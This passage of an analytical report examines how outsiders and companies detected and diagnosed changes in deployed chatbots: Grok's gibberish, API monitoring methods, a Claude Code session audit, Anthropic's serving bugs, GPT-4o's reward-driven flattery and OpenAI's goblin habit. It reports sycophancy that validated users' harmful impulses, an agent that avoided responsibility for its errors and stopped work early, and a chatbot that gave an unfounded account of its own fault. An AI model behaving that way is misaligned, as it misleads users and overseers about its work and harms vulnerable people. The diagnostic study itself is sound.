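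On August 20, the Grok account told a user that the "word salad" was a "rare temporary generation glitch". It said that the official status page listed no incidents and that starting a new chat usually solved the problem. Gizmodo treats the post as the chatbot's own reply and compares asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning to "asking a dog to do math". The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) presents the post as a company statement, but also reports that some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page.

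Gizmodo was right to be cautious, because a chatbot can write a plausible explanation of a fault without access to any server logs. Gizmodo (2025) reported that after X briefly suspended Grok in August 2025, the chatbot gave at least three contradictory reasons. The word "glitch" is therefore no evidence of a software fault. The clean status page is weak evidence too, because such pages mostly track errors and delays, and a server can deliver nonsense quickly and without an error.

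SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) does not appear to have published a cause by early December 2026. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the problem as resolved, but the summary is AI-written and gives no details of a fix. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that the company did publicly apologise for an outage two weeks later.

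The reports are slightly stronger evidence for a serving fault than for a training problem. The outputs they describe resemble the nonsense that faulty arithmetic caused in ChatGPT in 2024, and The American Bazaar found no similar complaints about Grok inside X. But Grok Lite may use different weights from the version on X, so a badly trained checkpoint could produce the same pattern. The links to reinforcement learning sites don't help distinguish between these explanations, because a model's choice of links doesn't record how it was trained. With a few request IDs, the company could have run the same inputs through the same weights on other servers.

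### Tracking probabilities from outside

Outsiders can also look for changes without waiting for complaints. Many companies sell access to models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests. The address that serves one model is called an endpoint, and some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes from these probabilities, using only the letter "x" as the prompt and a one-token reply.

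The probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because the server processes several users' requests together and different requests may reach different chips. The test therefore compares averages. It takes N replies from each of two periods and calculates the average logarithm of each token's probability. If a_i and b_i are the averages for token i in the two periods, and m is the number of tokens seen, the distance between the periods is

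S = (1/m) × Σ |a_i − b_i|.

Suppose the averages for two tokens move from −0.20 and −1.90 to −0.35 and −1.50. Then S is (0.15 + 0.40)/2, or 0.275. To check whether that is unusual, the test pools all 2N replies, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give an S of at least 0.275.

The researchers tried this on five small open models and 290 copies altered by extra training, random noise or missing weights. Tracking reached an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a method that compares longer replies. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra test, but it is much cheaper. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with tracking, $332 with the algebra questions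 and $146 with the longer replies.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate changes may be 35. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37. Those changes may have come from the host's software or chips rather than from altered weights. The researchers asked some of the providers, but none confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

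The live study was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. Because the team had no way to check its alarms, it flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The study also compared each 24-hour window only with the one before, so a slow drift could go unnoticed. Its 37 suspected changes are probably an undercount, and they do not show whether any answers got worse.

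### Tests that need only text

Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded to Chauvin and colleagues returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, B3IT, that works without them. It searches for "border inputs", which are prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

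These prompts are sensitive because of how models choose tokens. A model gives each token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. If two tokens have equal scores, each appears half the time at any temperature. If a small change to the weights then raises one token's score by 0.01, its share rises only to 50.25% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds in its favor become e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1.

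Exact ties should be almost impossible, but rounding and small variations between requests make near-ties behave like exact ties. To find border inputs, B3IT sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The search found at least one border input for 78% of 131 endpoints. It failed for two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

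B3IT then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later takes three new answers to each. A model that is evenly split between two answers will still give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so a single prompt is not enough. In tests on altered open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a yearly cost of $2.20. The best other text-only method cost $67 and reached 0.88.

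In live use, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. A change counted as lasting only if it followed at least four steady days and persisted for four more, so a fault that engineers fixed within a day or two would not be counted.

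The monitor by Leshin and colleagues takes a broader sample, with 800 short requests for each check. It turns the replies into embeddings and calculates the energy distance for each prompt,

2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where X and X′ are replies from the old sample, Y and Y′ are replies from the new one, and E|·| is the average distance. The result is near zero when replies from different periods are no further apart than replies from the same period. Unlike B3IT, this method uses the same prompts for every model, so it needs no search at the start and none after a change.

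| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT | Leshin and colleagues' monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the endpoint must return | Token probabilities | First word of the output | Short replies |
| Requests per check | 1 an hour, compared in groups of 24 | 15 | 800 |
| Live results | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints | 8 changes on 53 endpoints | Large differences between hosts of one model |
| Outside confirmation | None | One public notice | One host's reply |

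In live monitoring, log-probability tracking detected changes at a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, and B3IT at about 2.4. These rates aren't directly comparable because the two studies monitored different endpoints and used different rules for raising an alarm.

None of the three methods can identify the cause of a change. A new checkpoint, different standing instructions and a different chip can all change the same probabilities. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues learned the cause of one endpoint's change only when its host, Parasail, told them it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

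Comparisons can still narrow the search. When several companies host the same open model and only one host's outputs drift, the published weights are an unlikely cause. In November 2025, nearly every check of Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra found a change, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable. Testing the API and the finished product separately also helps. According to InfoQ, the three faults behind the Claude Code complaints did not affect the API, so an API test could have found no change even though the complaints were correct. A test of only the first token would also miss a fault that begins later in a reply, such as a loop.

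### An audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

People who use a coding agent all day can also find evidence in their own logs. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files from January 30 to April 1, 2026. The files contain 234,760 tool calls, the actions the agent takes to read files, edit them and run programs. InfoQ credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo, who published it on GitHub. Claude did the analysis and wrote the report.

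| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures are useful here because they record what the agent did rather than whether anyone liked it. An agent that edits files without reading them is also likely to break nearby code, so a change in how often it does this matters to the user. The audit also checked a rumour that Claude reasoned least during American working hours. After March 8, its estimate of reasoning length was about 18% lower outside those hours than during them.

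Other figures are weaker. The user had written a script to catch the agent when it tried to stop early or avoid responsibility for an error. According to the audit, the script caught the agent doing this 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user added each phrase to the script after an incident, so the earlier zero may be partly due to when the script came into use. The total also doesn't match its breakdowns, which add up to 149 across the five categories and 176 across the daily counts. The first period has only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the last.

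According to the audit, the cause was a reduction in how much Claude reasoned. The median length of the reasoning, estimated from a field stored alongside it, had dropped by about 67% by late February. Between March 5 and March 12, Anthropic also began to hide the reasoning from users, which, according to the audit, kept them from seeing the reduction. In his reply, bcherny said that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. But he named two other changes that would have affected its length. On February 9, the new model began to set the length of its own reasoning, and on March 3, the default effort dropped to medium.

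The audit's weekly figures fit a reduction in reasoning, but they do not fit the audit's claim that the fall in quality precisely matched the hiding of the reasoning. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the reasoning began to disappear from view. The February 9 change fits the timing of this fall much better. The user also went from at most three sessions at a time to ten or more, across more projects, but this happened mainly in early March, so it does not easily explain the earlier fall.

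InfoQ writes that the symptoms align closely with the three causes Anthropic later identified, but the dates only partly support this. The lower default effort falls within the audit's period. The bug that erased reasoning began on March 26, less than a week before the data ends, and the instruction to keep replies short came after that, on April 16. None of the three explains the symptoms in February. To test the remaining explanations, the user could have saved a set of old tasks with the matching copies of the code, then run each task several times with the new reasoning feature on and off and at both effort settings.

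## Four chatbot incidents, two from software and two from rewards

Users can show that a chatbot has changed, but usually only the company has the server logs, code and training records needed to find out why. Anthropic and OpenAI have published dated accounts of four investigations into such changes. Two traced the cause to software and two to a reward. In all four, people noticed something that the company's standard tests had missed or rated as minor.

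### Anthropic's serving faults, August to September 2025

Three serving faults overlapped on the machines that run Anthropic's Claude models.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | Fix deployed September 4; in place on Anthropic's own platforms and Google's by September 16 |
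| Stray characters | August 25 | Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28; Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Rollback on September 2 |
| Likeliest token dropped | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The first complaints came in early August, when misrouting affected fewer than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic could not tell them from the complaints it normally receives, and opened an investigation only in late August, after they had persisted and become more frequent. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests across its servers, sent more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but engineers did not immediately connect the jump to the change.

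The misrouted requests were of ordinary length but went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. Anthropic does not explain why these servers gave worse answers. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again for the next message.

Sticky routing, which keeps a conversation on the same server, changes who notices a fault. Suppose every conversation has 20 requests and 0.8% of all requests are misrouted. If the router chose a new server for each request, about 15% of conversations would include a misrouted request, and most of those would include only one. With sticky routing, only 0.8% of conversations would be affected, but every request in them would go to the wrong server. The real system was somewhere in between. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many, while others saw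 nothing unusual.

Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. A developer who tested Claude through Google would almost certainly have found no misrouting.

The stray characters were easier to recognise, since few people would mistake a Thai greeting in an English answer for a matter of style. The same fault put obvious syntax errors into code. It affected only Anthropic's own API, on TPUs (Google's AI chips). Engineers withdrew the faulty setting eight days after it went live and have since added a test for unexpected characters to the release process.

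### The compiler bug

The dropped tokens go back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude on TPUs sometimes lost its most probable token at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. The cause was a rounding mismatch. Claude's probabilities were in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, ran some steps in a more precise 32-bit format because the chip handles that format faster.

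A simplified example shows how a token can disappear this way. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012. Near that value, the 16-bit format can store only multiples of 1/512, so the probability is stored as 0.4004. If one step calculates the highest probability in 32 bits as 0.4012, and the next step keeps only tokens whose stored probability is at least 0.4012, the most likely token is dropped.

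The engineers added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, they shipped a rewrite of the token-selection code that removed the rounding mismatch, and they took out the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But it had also been hiding a bug in the approximate method the code used to find the most probable tokens quickly. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. With certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results.

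The harm from a dropped token depends on the text. In the earlier greeting example, if "hello" were dropped, "hi" would get 90% of the remaining probability, and the reader would notice nothing. In a computer program, the likeliest token may be the only closing bracket that works, so dropping it would break the program.

This bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so a prompt could fail once and then work. The engineers eventually isolated the search step in a small program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, which is strong evidence that the weights were not the cause. They switched to an exact search, which by then took much less compute than it used to, and moved some further steps to 32-bit precision.

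The evidence is weaker for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic rolled back the change for Opus 3 because users' reports were compatible with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

### Why the tests looked normal

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements and spot checks, and then a canary deployment. None of these showed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer to a test question can still be right.

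The tests were also unlikely to detect the misrouting because it would have changed their scores so little. On a benchmark of 500 questions that a model answers with 80% accuracy, the standard error of the score is 1.8 percentage points. Misrouting 0.8% of the questions would lower the score by less than 0.8 points even if every misrouted answer were wrong. At the peak of 16%, a 10-point loss of accuracy on misrouted questions would lower the score by 1.6 points, which is still less than one standard error. Even these small drops would appear only if the test questions were routed in the same way as users' messages. Anthropic committed to running quality tests continuously on its live systems only after the incident.

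Privacy controls also slowed the search. Engineers have limited access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not look at the bad replies. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for privacy, but it means engineers depend more on users to report bad replies with the feedback button.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic explained another run of complaints, this time caused by product-layer faults. Between early March and mid-April, it had shipped three changes that each made Claude Code worse in a different way. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

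| Change | Shipped | Undone or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limit in the standing instructions | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Users complained soon after the first change, and Anthropic began to investigate in early March. It quickly confirmed that its API and the servers behind it were unaffected, which pointed to the software around the model. At first, neither the company's tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems.

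Anthropic lowered the default effort setting deliberately. In February, Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at high effort, and the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company knew about the loss of quality and judged it worth the time saved. Users disagreed. Anthropic tried to make the setting more visible with a notice at start-up and a selector, but most people stayed on the default.

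The model was healthy, but it looked like a hung program at one setting and a worse model at the next. An operator who saw only the complaints might have suspected a server fault in February and a bad checkpoint in March.

### Reasoning cleared on every turn

The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code sends the whole conversation with each user message, and Anthropic's servers cache the work they have already done on it so that the next request is cheaper and faster. The servers discard the cache after a period of inactivity. If a session had been idle for over an hour, they would have to process the conversation again anyway, so the engineers decided to remove the old reasoning at that point so that there would be less to process.

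Because of the bug, every later request stripped the reasoning again and kept only the latest block. A message sent while Claude was using a tool counted as a new turn, so Claude lost even the reasoning behind the current step. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

The bug also caused cache misses. Each request left out text that the previous one had contained, so the saved work no longer matched and the servers had to process more of the conversation again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. The cache misses could have been a useful clue, because an operator can count them without judging any replies, and a jump in them is hard to explain by a change in the weights.

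The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by employees. A test that opens a new session, runs a task and closes it never reaches the one-hour mark. An unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers did not see it even when they tried the version that customers had. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated review tool on the faulty code changes, together with the related code. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6.

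### The word limit

The third change was an instruction added with the launch of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

The 3% drop appeared only in the later line-by-line tests. Because Opus 4.6 dropped as much as Opus 4.7, the new weights could not explain it. A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model completes 70% of its tasks, a three-point drop is only about twice the standard error of the difference, even with 1,900 separate tasks for each version.

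For anyone who had installed the update, Claude Code should have been free of all three faults between April 10, when the reasoning bug ended, and April 16, when the word limit took effect. If the three changes explain the complaints, as Anthropic says, new complaints about quality should have fallen in those six days and risen again afterwards. Anthropic has not published the complaint counts needed to check this.

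### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. Signs of trouble had appeared earlier, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

- March 2025: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders receive a wave of puzzling emails from people who feel that ChatGPT understands them as no person ever has.
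- April, before the release: A version known inside the company as HH does best in A/B tests, which compare versions on small groups of users. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone says that HH feels off.
- April 24–25: OpenAI releases HH to everyone. Users complain at once.
- April 27: OpenAI decides to withdraw it, and changes the standing instructions late that night.
- April 28: The rollback begins and takes about a day. Teams examine how HH differed from earlier versions and conclude that its training gave too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

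Users complained about ChatGPT's judgement rather than about errors. One user asked mockingly whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update's new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, its changes to memory, and its fresher data may all have contributed. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

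An invented example shows how a balance of rewards can tip. Suppose the total is

total reward = main reward + w × rating reward

where w is the weight of the users' ratings. A candid answer to a bad business plan earns 1.0 from the main reward and 0.5 from the ratings, and a flattering answer earns 0.8 and 0.9.

| Weights | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward 1, ratings 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
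| Main reward 1, ratings 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| Main reward 0.5, ratings 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

At the first setting, the ratings add useful information and the candid answer still scores higher. Doubling the ratings' weight makes the flattering answer score higher, and so does halving the main reward's weight alone. With the KL penalty at β = 0.1, moving from the first setting to the second multiplies the odds of the flattering answer against the candid one by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. So two changes that each pass a test separately could cause a problem together.

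### What OpenAI's tests showed

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Its A/B tests looked even better, because users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back every day, but the reward also included users' approval.

People can prefer flattery that does them no good. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises three experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science*. Advice that validated the participants made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Yet they rated the validating assistants higher and trusted them more, so an A/B test of preferences would have picked the wrong assistant.

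OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so OpenAI relied on the opinion of its expert testers. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. In both accounts, people inside the company had doubts, but it released HH because the numbers were good.

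The rollback worked, but it restored a version that had the same fault in a milder form. HH's predecessor, GG, dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI did not want to roll back further, since that would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GG also complicates the explanation, because if a version from March was already too flattering, a reward introduced with the April update cannot be the whole cause. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, so earlier versions may have been under a weaker form of the same pressure. The direct test would have been to retrain HH without the new reward, but OpenAI has not published such an experiment.

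GG remained ChatGPT's default after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. The cases do not show how much any one version contributed, but they are a reason to doubt that rolling back HH ended the problem. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating.

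### The goblin habit, November 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors, and the pattern lasted through several models. A single mention was harmless and could even be charming, so no individual reply looked like a fault.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complain that ChatGPT is oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who has met a few goblins asks colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal habits |
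| March 2026 | After the launch of GPT-5.4, staff and users notice a larger rise. OpenAI retires the "Nerdy" personality in the middle of the month |
| Between GPT-5.4's launch and late April | A second analysis leads to the reward |
| April 2026 | Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex notice the habit at once, and OpenAI adds an instruction against it |
| April 29, 2026 | OpenAI publishes its explanation |

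The November check found that use of "goblin" had risen 175% and use of "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute figures. The habit had not lowered any test score or disturbed a training curve, and either sign might have helped trace it to a particular change.

The decisive step in the second analysis was to divide the traffic by personality, a setting with which users could choose ChatGPT's tone. The 78-fold gap between Nerdy and other traffic comes from dividing each group's percentage of "goblin" mentions by its percentage of all responses:

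Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

The first result is about 78 times the second. A habit picked up from a general internet trend would have been spread much more evenly.

This result did not yet show that a reward was responsible. Nerdy's standing instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and those instructions alone could have produced the goblins. OpenAI had to look at the training itself to tell whether the cause was the instructions or a reward.

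### From the personality to the reward

Researchers used Codex to help collect outputs from reinforcement learning and compare those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. They then checked how each reward had scored the two groups. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

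That percentage is a share of datasets, not of answers, and it does not measure how large the advantage was. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits is 21, with 16 in favour of the creatures. If each dataset were independent and equally likely to go either way, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely. The comparison controls for the subject of the task but not for the style of the answer, so the reward may have favoured playful writing in general, including mentions of goblins. The distinction matters little for a repair, because training made the word more common in either case.

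The reward could explain the goblins under Nerdy, but it applied only there, and the word was also spreading elsewhere. The researchers tracked how often the word appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the word went from 1 in 50 replies to 3 in 50 with the instructions, it might go from 1 in 4,000 to 3 in 4,000 without them.

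This is the best evidence that the habit was a learned fault, since the standing instructions could not have caused a rise in replies written without them. If that training raised both rates in proportion, the 78-fold gap between them must come largely from the instructions or from earlier training. So although the gap led the researchers to the right reward, it does not measure that reward's effect.

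Reused text probably helped the habit spread. Developers often use one model's outputs as training examples for the next. If the rewarded outputs mention goblins, the next model learns the word as part of good writing, uses it more, and supplies more such examples. OpenAI searched the example data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that removed every mention of an animal would also have removed good text.

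### The patch and the repair

Retiring the Nerdy personality, a product change, reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's replies. The expected drop was about two thirds, assuming former Nerdy users then got goblins at the same rate as everyone else. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and no product setting could account for those mentions.

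OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit. For Codex, the company instead instructed the model to avoid the creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction was in a file OpenAI had published with the code for Codex. People had noticed it before OpenAI explained it.

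OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone could run the same task with and without it and see what behavior the instruction suppressed. The lasting fix was the change to training, but OpenAI's account has no figures for a model trained entirely after that change, so it does not show how well the fix worked.

### How the four compare

| Incident | Delay to detection | What the usual checks showed | Clue that settled the cause |
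|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's servers | About three weeks until the investigation; eight days for the stray characters | Benchmarks and canaries looked normal | For the compiler bug, wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors |
| Claude Code | Days until the investigation; over a week to find the reasoning bug; four days for the word limit | A small loss from lower effort; no loss from the other changes | Healthy API; effect of removing instructions line by line |
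| GPT-4o | About three days after release, though testers had doubts before it | Offline tests and A/B tests looked good | Too much weight on liked conversations, from a comparison of training ingredients |
| Goblins | Measured in November; at least four months until the cause | No failing test | Higher reward for creature words on the same tasks; a similar rise without the Nerdy instructions |

Software faults were not consistently quicker to find than reward faults. OpenAI recognised the flattery within days because it was obvious in ordinary use and affected everyone at once. The goblins and the misrouting began in a small share of replies and took much longer to find.

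The incidents differed more in the kind of proof available. Anthropic's engineers could hold the model constant and change one thing around it, such as the chip or a line of instructions. OpenAI had to compare how rewards had scored text during training. It did this in detail in the goblin audit, but its case against the GPT-4o reward rests on a comparison of what went into training and on the company's judgement. All four accounts come mainly from the companies responsible, and only the GPT-4o incident has had an independent investigation of comparable depth.

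Neither reward case looked like an outage. The flattering replies and the ones with goblins were complete, fluent and on the subject, though the software developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's longer account of the flattery to a good outage postmortem for a "personality bug". Software caused all the outputs that looked broken: Thai characters, syntax errors and a forgetful agent that kept repeating itself. Rewards may cause broken-looking output too, but companies choose which incidents to explain, and a checkpoint that returned blanks would probably fail its tests before anyone outside saw it. We therefore can't tell from these four cases how often a reward produces blank or garbled replies in a live chatbot, or whether an operator would recognise them. The Codex and Grok incidents don't help answer either question, because Codex's problems had mixed causes and Grok's gibberish is unexplained.

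Wu and colleagues report that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model the Chinese company Xiaomi launched on September 22, 2026, sometimes made the same tool call more than once in a single response, with identical inputs. From outside, this could easily look like a program that keeps resending a request. On September 25, Xiaomi replaced the model with a version that repeated itself less, under the same name. Xiaomi's decision to fix the problem by replacing the model suggests that the fault was learned, but the rate of repetition also varied with the software that ran the agent, and the review does not trace the fault to a reward.

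## Recommendation feeds that narrow or go wrong

A chatbot learns from rewards during training runs that a company starts and ends, but many recommendation feeds keep learning while people use them. These feeds learn from clicks on items they selected. This loop can narrow a feed to a few kinds of item even when all the software works correctly.

Suppose a feed tries two videos that people would click equally often, 10% of the time. After 100 showings each, video A happens to have 12 clicks and video B has 8. If the feed always picks the video with the higher measured rate, it now shows only A. A's measured rate drifts down to about 10%, but B's stays at 8% because nobody sees B again. The overall click rate stays at 10%, so a dashboard of clicks looks normal, but catalogue coverage, the share of available videos that the feed shows, would fall.

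In this example nobody's taste has changed. The loop is stronger if watching one kind of video also makes people want more of it.

### A model of runaway interest

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) analysed that stronger loop in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They use "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interests, and "filter bubble" for the feed's selection of limited content.

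Write μ_t(a) for a person's interest in item a at step t. At each step the feed shows some items, the person clicks or doesn't, and both the feed's estimates and the person's interests may change. The distance from the starting interests is

‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = √( Σ (μ_t(a) − μ_0(a))² )

summed over all items. Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance eventually passes every limit, even if it shrinks again in between. They are strongly degenerate if it grows towards infinity and stays large. Both definitions require this to happen with probability 1.

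Jiang and colleagues then prove what is sufficient for an item that the feed shows again and again.

- For weak degeneracy, there must be some level of interest at or above which interest always has a chance of rising, and at or below which it always has a chance of falling. The proof also needs a technical continuity condition.
- For strong degeneracy, each change must also have a maximum size. Very high interest must rise on average by at least a fixed amount per step, and very low interest must fall by at least that amount.

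Even an interest that moves one point up or down on the toss of a fair coin meets the weak condition, without any reinforcement. The strong condition describes a feedback loop, in which liking something leads to liking it more.

In a simple version of the model, a person's interest in an item, μ, changes with each showing according to μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b. With b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, a k of 0.1 raises the interest to 117 after 50 showings. If people tire of the item, and k is −0.1, the interest falls to 0.005. People may not behave as the model assumes. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens in which recommendations narrowed over time, but also a Facebook study in which people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm.

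### Accuracy, exploration and new items

The simulation used to compare feeds had one person and 100 items, with five items shown at each of 5,000 steps. The chance of a click was 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ was the person's interest in the item. A click changed that interest by δ, and the lack of a click changed it by −δ. Each item had its own δ between −0.01 and 0.01. Interest in an item with a δ of 0.01 can rise by almost 50 points if the item appears at every step, and a μ of 5 already means a 99% chance of a click.

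| Feed | How it picks items | Speed of degeneracy | Growth in the pool that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Highest δ | Fastest | None tested |
| Oracle | Highest current interest, known exactly | Second | None tested |
| Thompson sampling | Random guesses at click rates, which vary more for little-shown items | Third | In proportion to time |
| Upper confidence bound | Unseen items first, then a high click rate or few showings | Fourth | With the square root of time, almost completely |
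| Random | By chance | Slowest | With the square root of time |

The two oracles, which have perfect information, narrow the feed fastest. A team that improves its click predictions could therefore narrow the feed faster even as its main quality measure improves.

The effect of exploration, which means deliberately showing items that don't have the highest predicted score, depends on the amount. Adding a little random noise to the Oracle's scores made interests degenerate faster, because the feed came across items with a higher δ than those it had ranked highest at first. Larger amounts of noise slowed the degeneration again.

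The last column of the table follows from a counting argument. A feed with a fixed catalogue must show at least one item an unlimited number of times, but a feed whose catalogue keeps growing can limit how many times it shows each one. In the simulation, the pool started at 100 items and after 10,000 steps reached 600 when it grew with the square root of time, and 50,100 when it grew in proportion to time. Adding items may help a video app less than this suggests, because an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and an app that receives a million new videos a day may receive hardly any new topics.

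The simulation has a flaw, though it doesn't overturn the main result. The paper says interest runs away for every item, but its formula pulls interest back towards zero when δ is negative, as it is for about half the items. The other half produce the degeneracy. The paper also acknowledges that it treats items and users as independent, and that a real operator can't observe interest directly and would need a proxy for it.

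### Variety for one person and variety for everyone

Some earlier studies found a "diversity paradox", in which recommendations widen what each person consumes but concentrate demand on fewer items overall. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) examined this paradox with simulations based on the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people across 1,448 items and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users across 9,254 artists.

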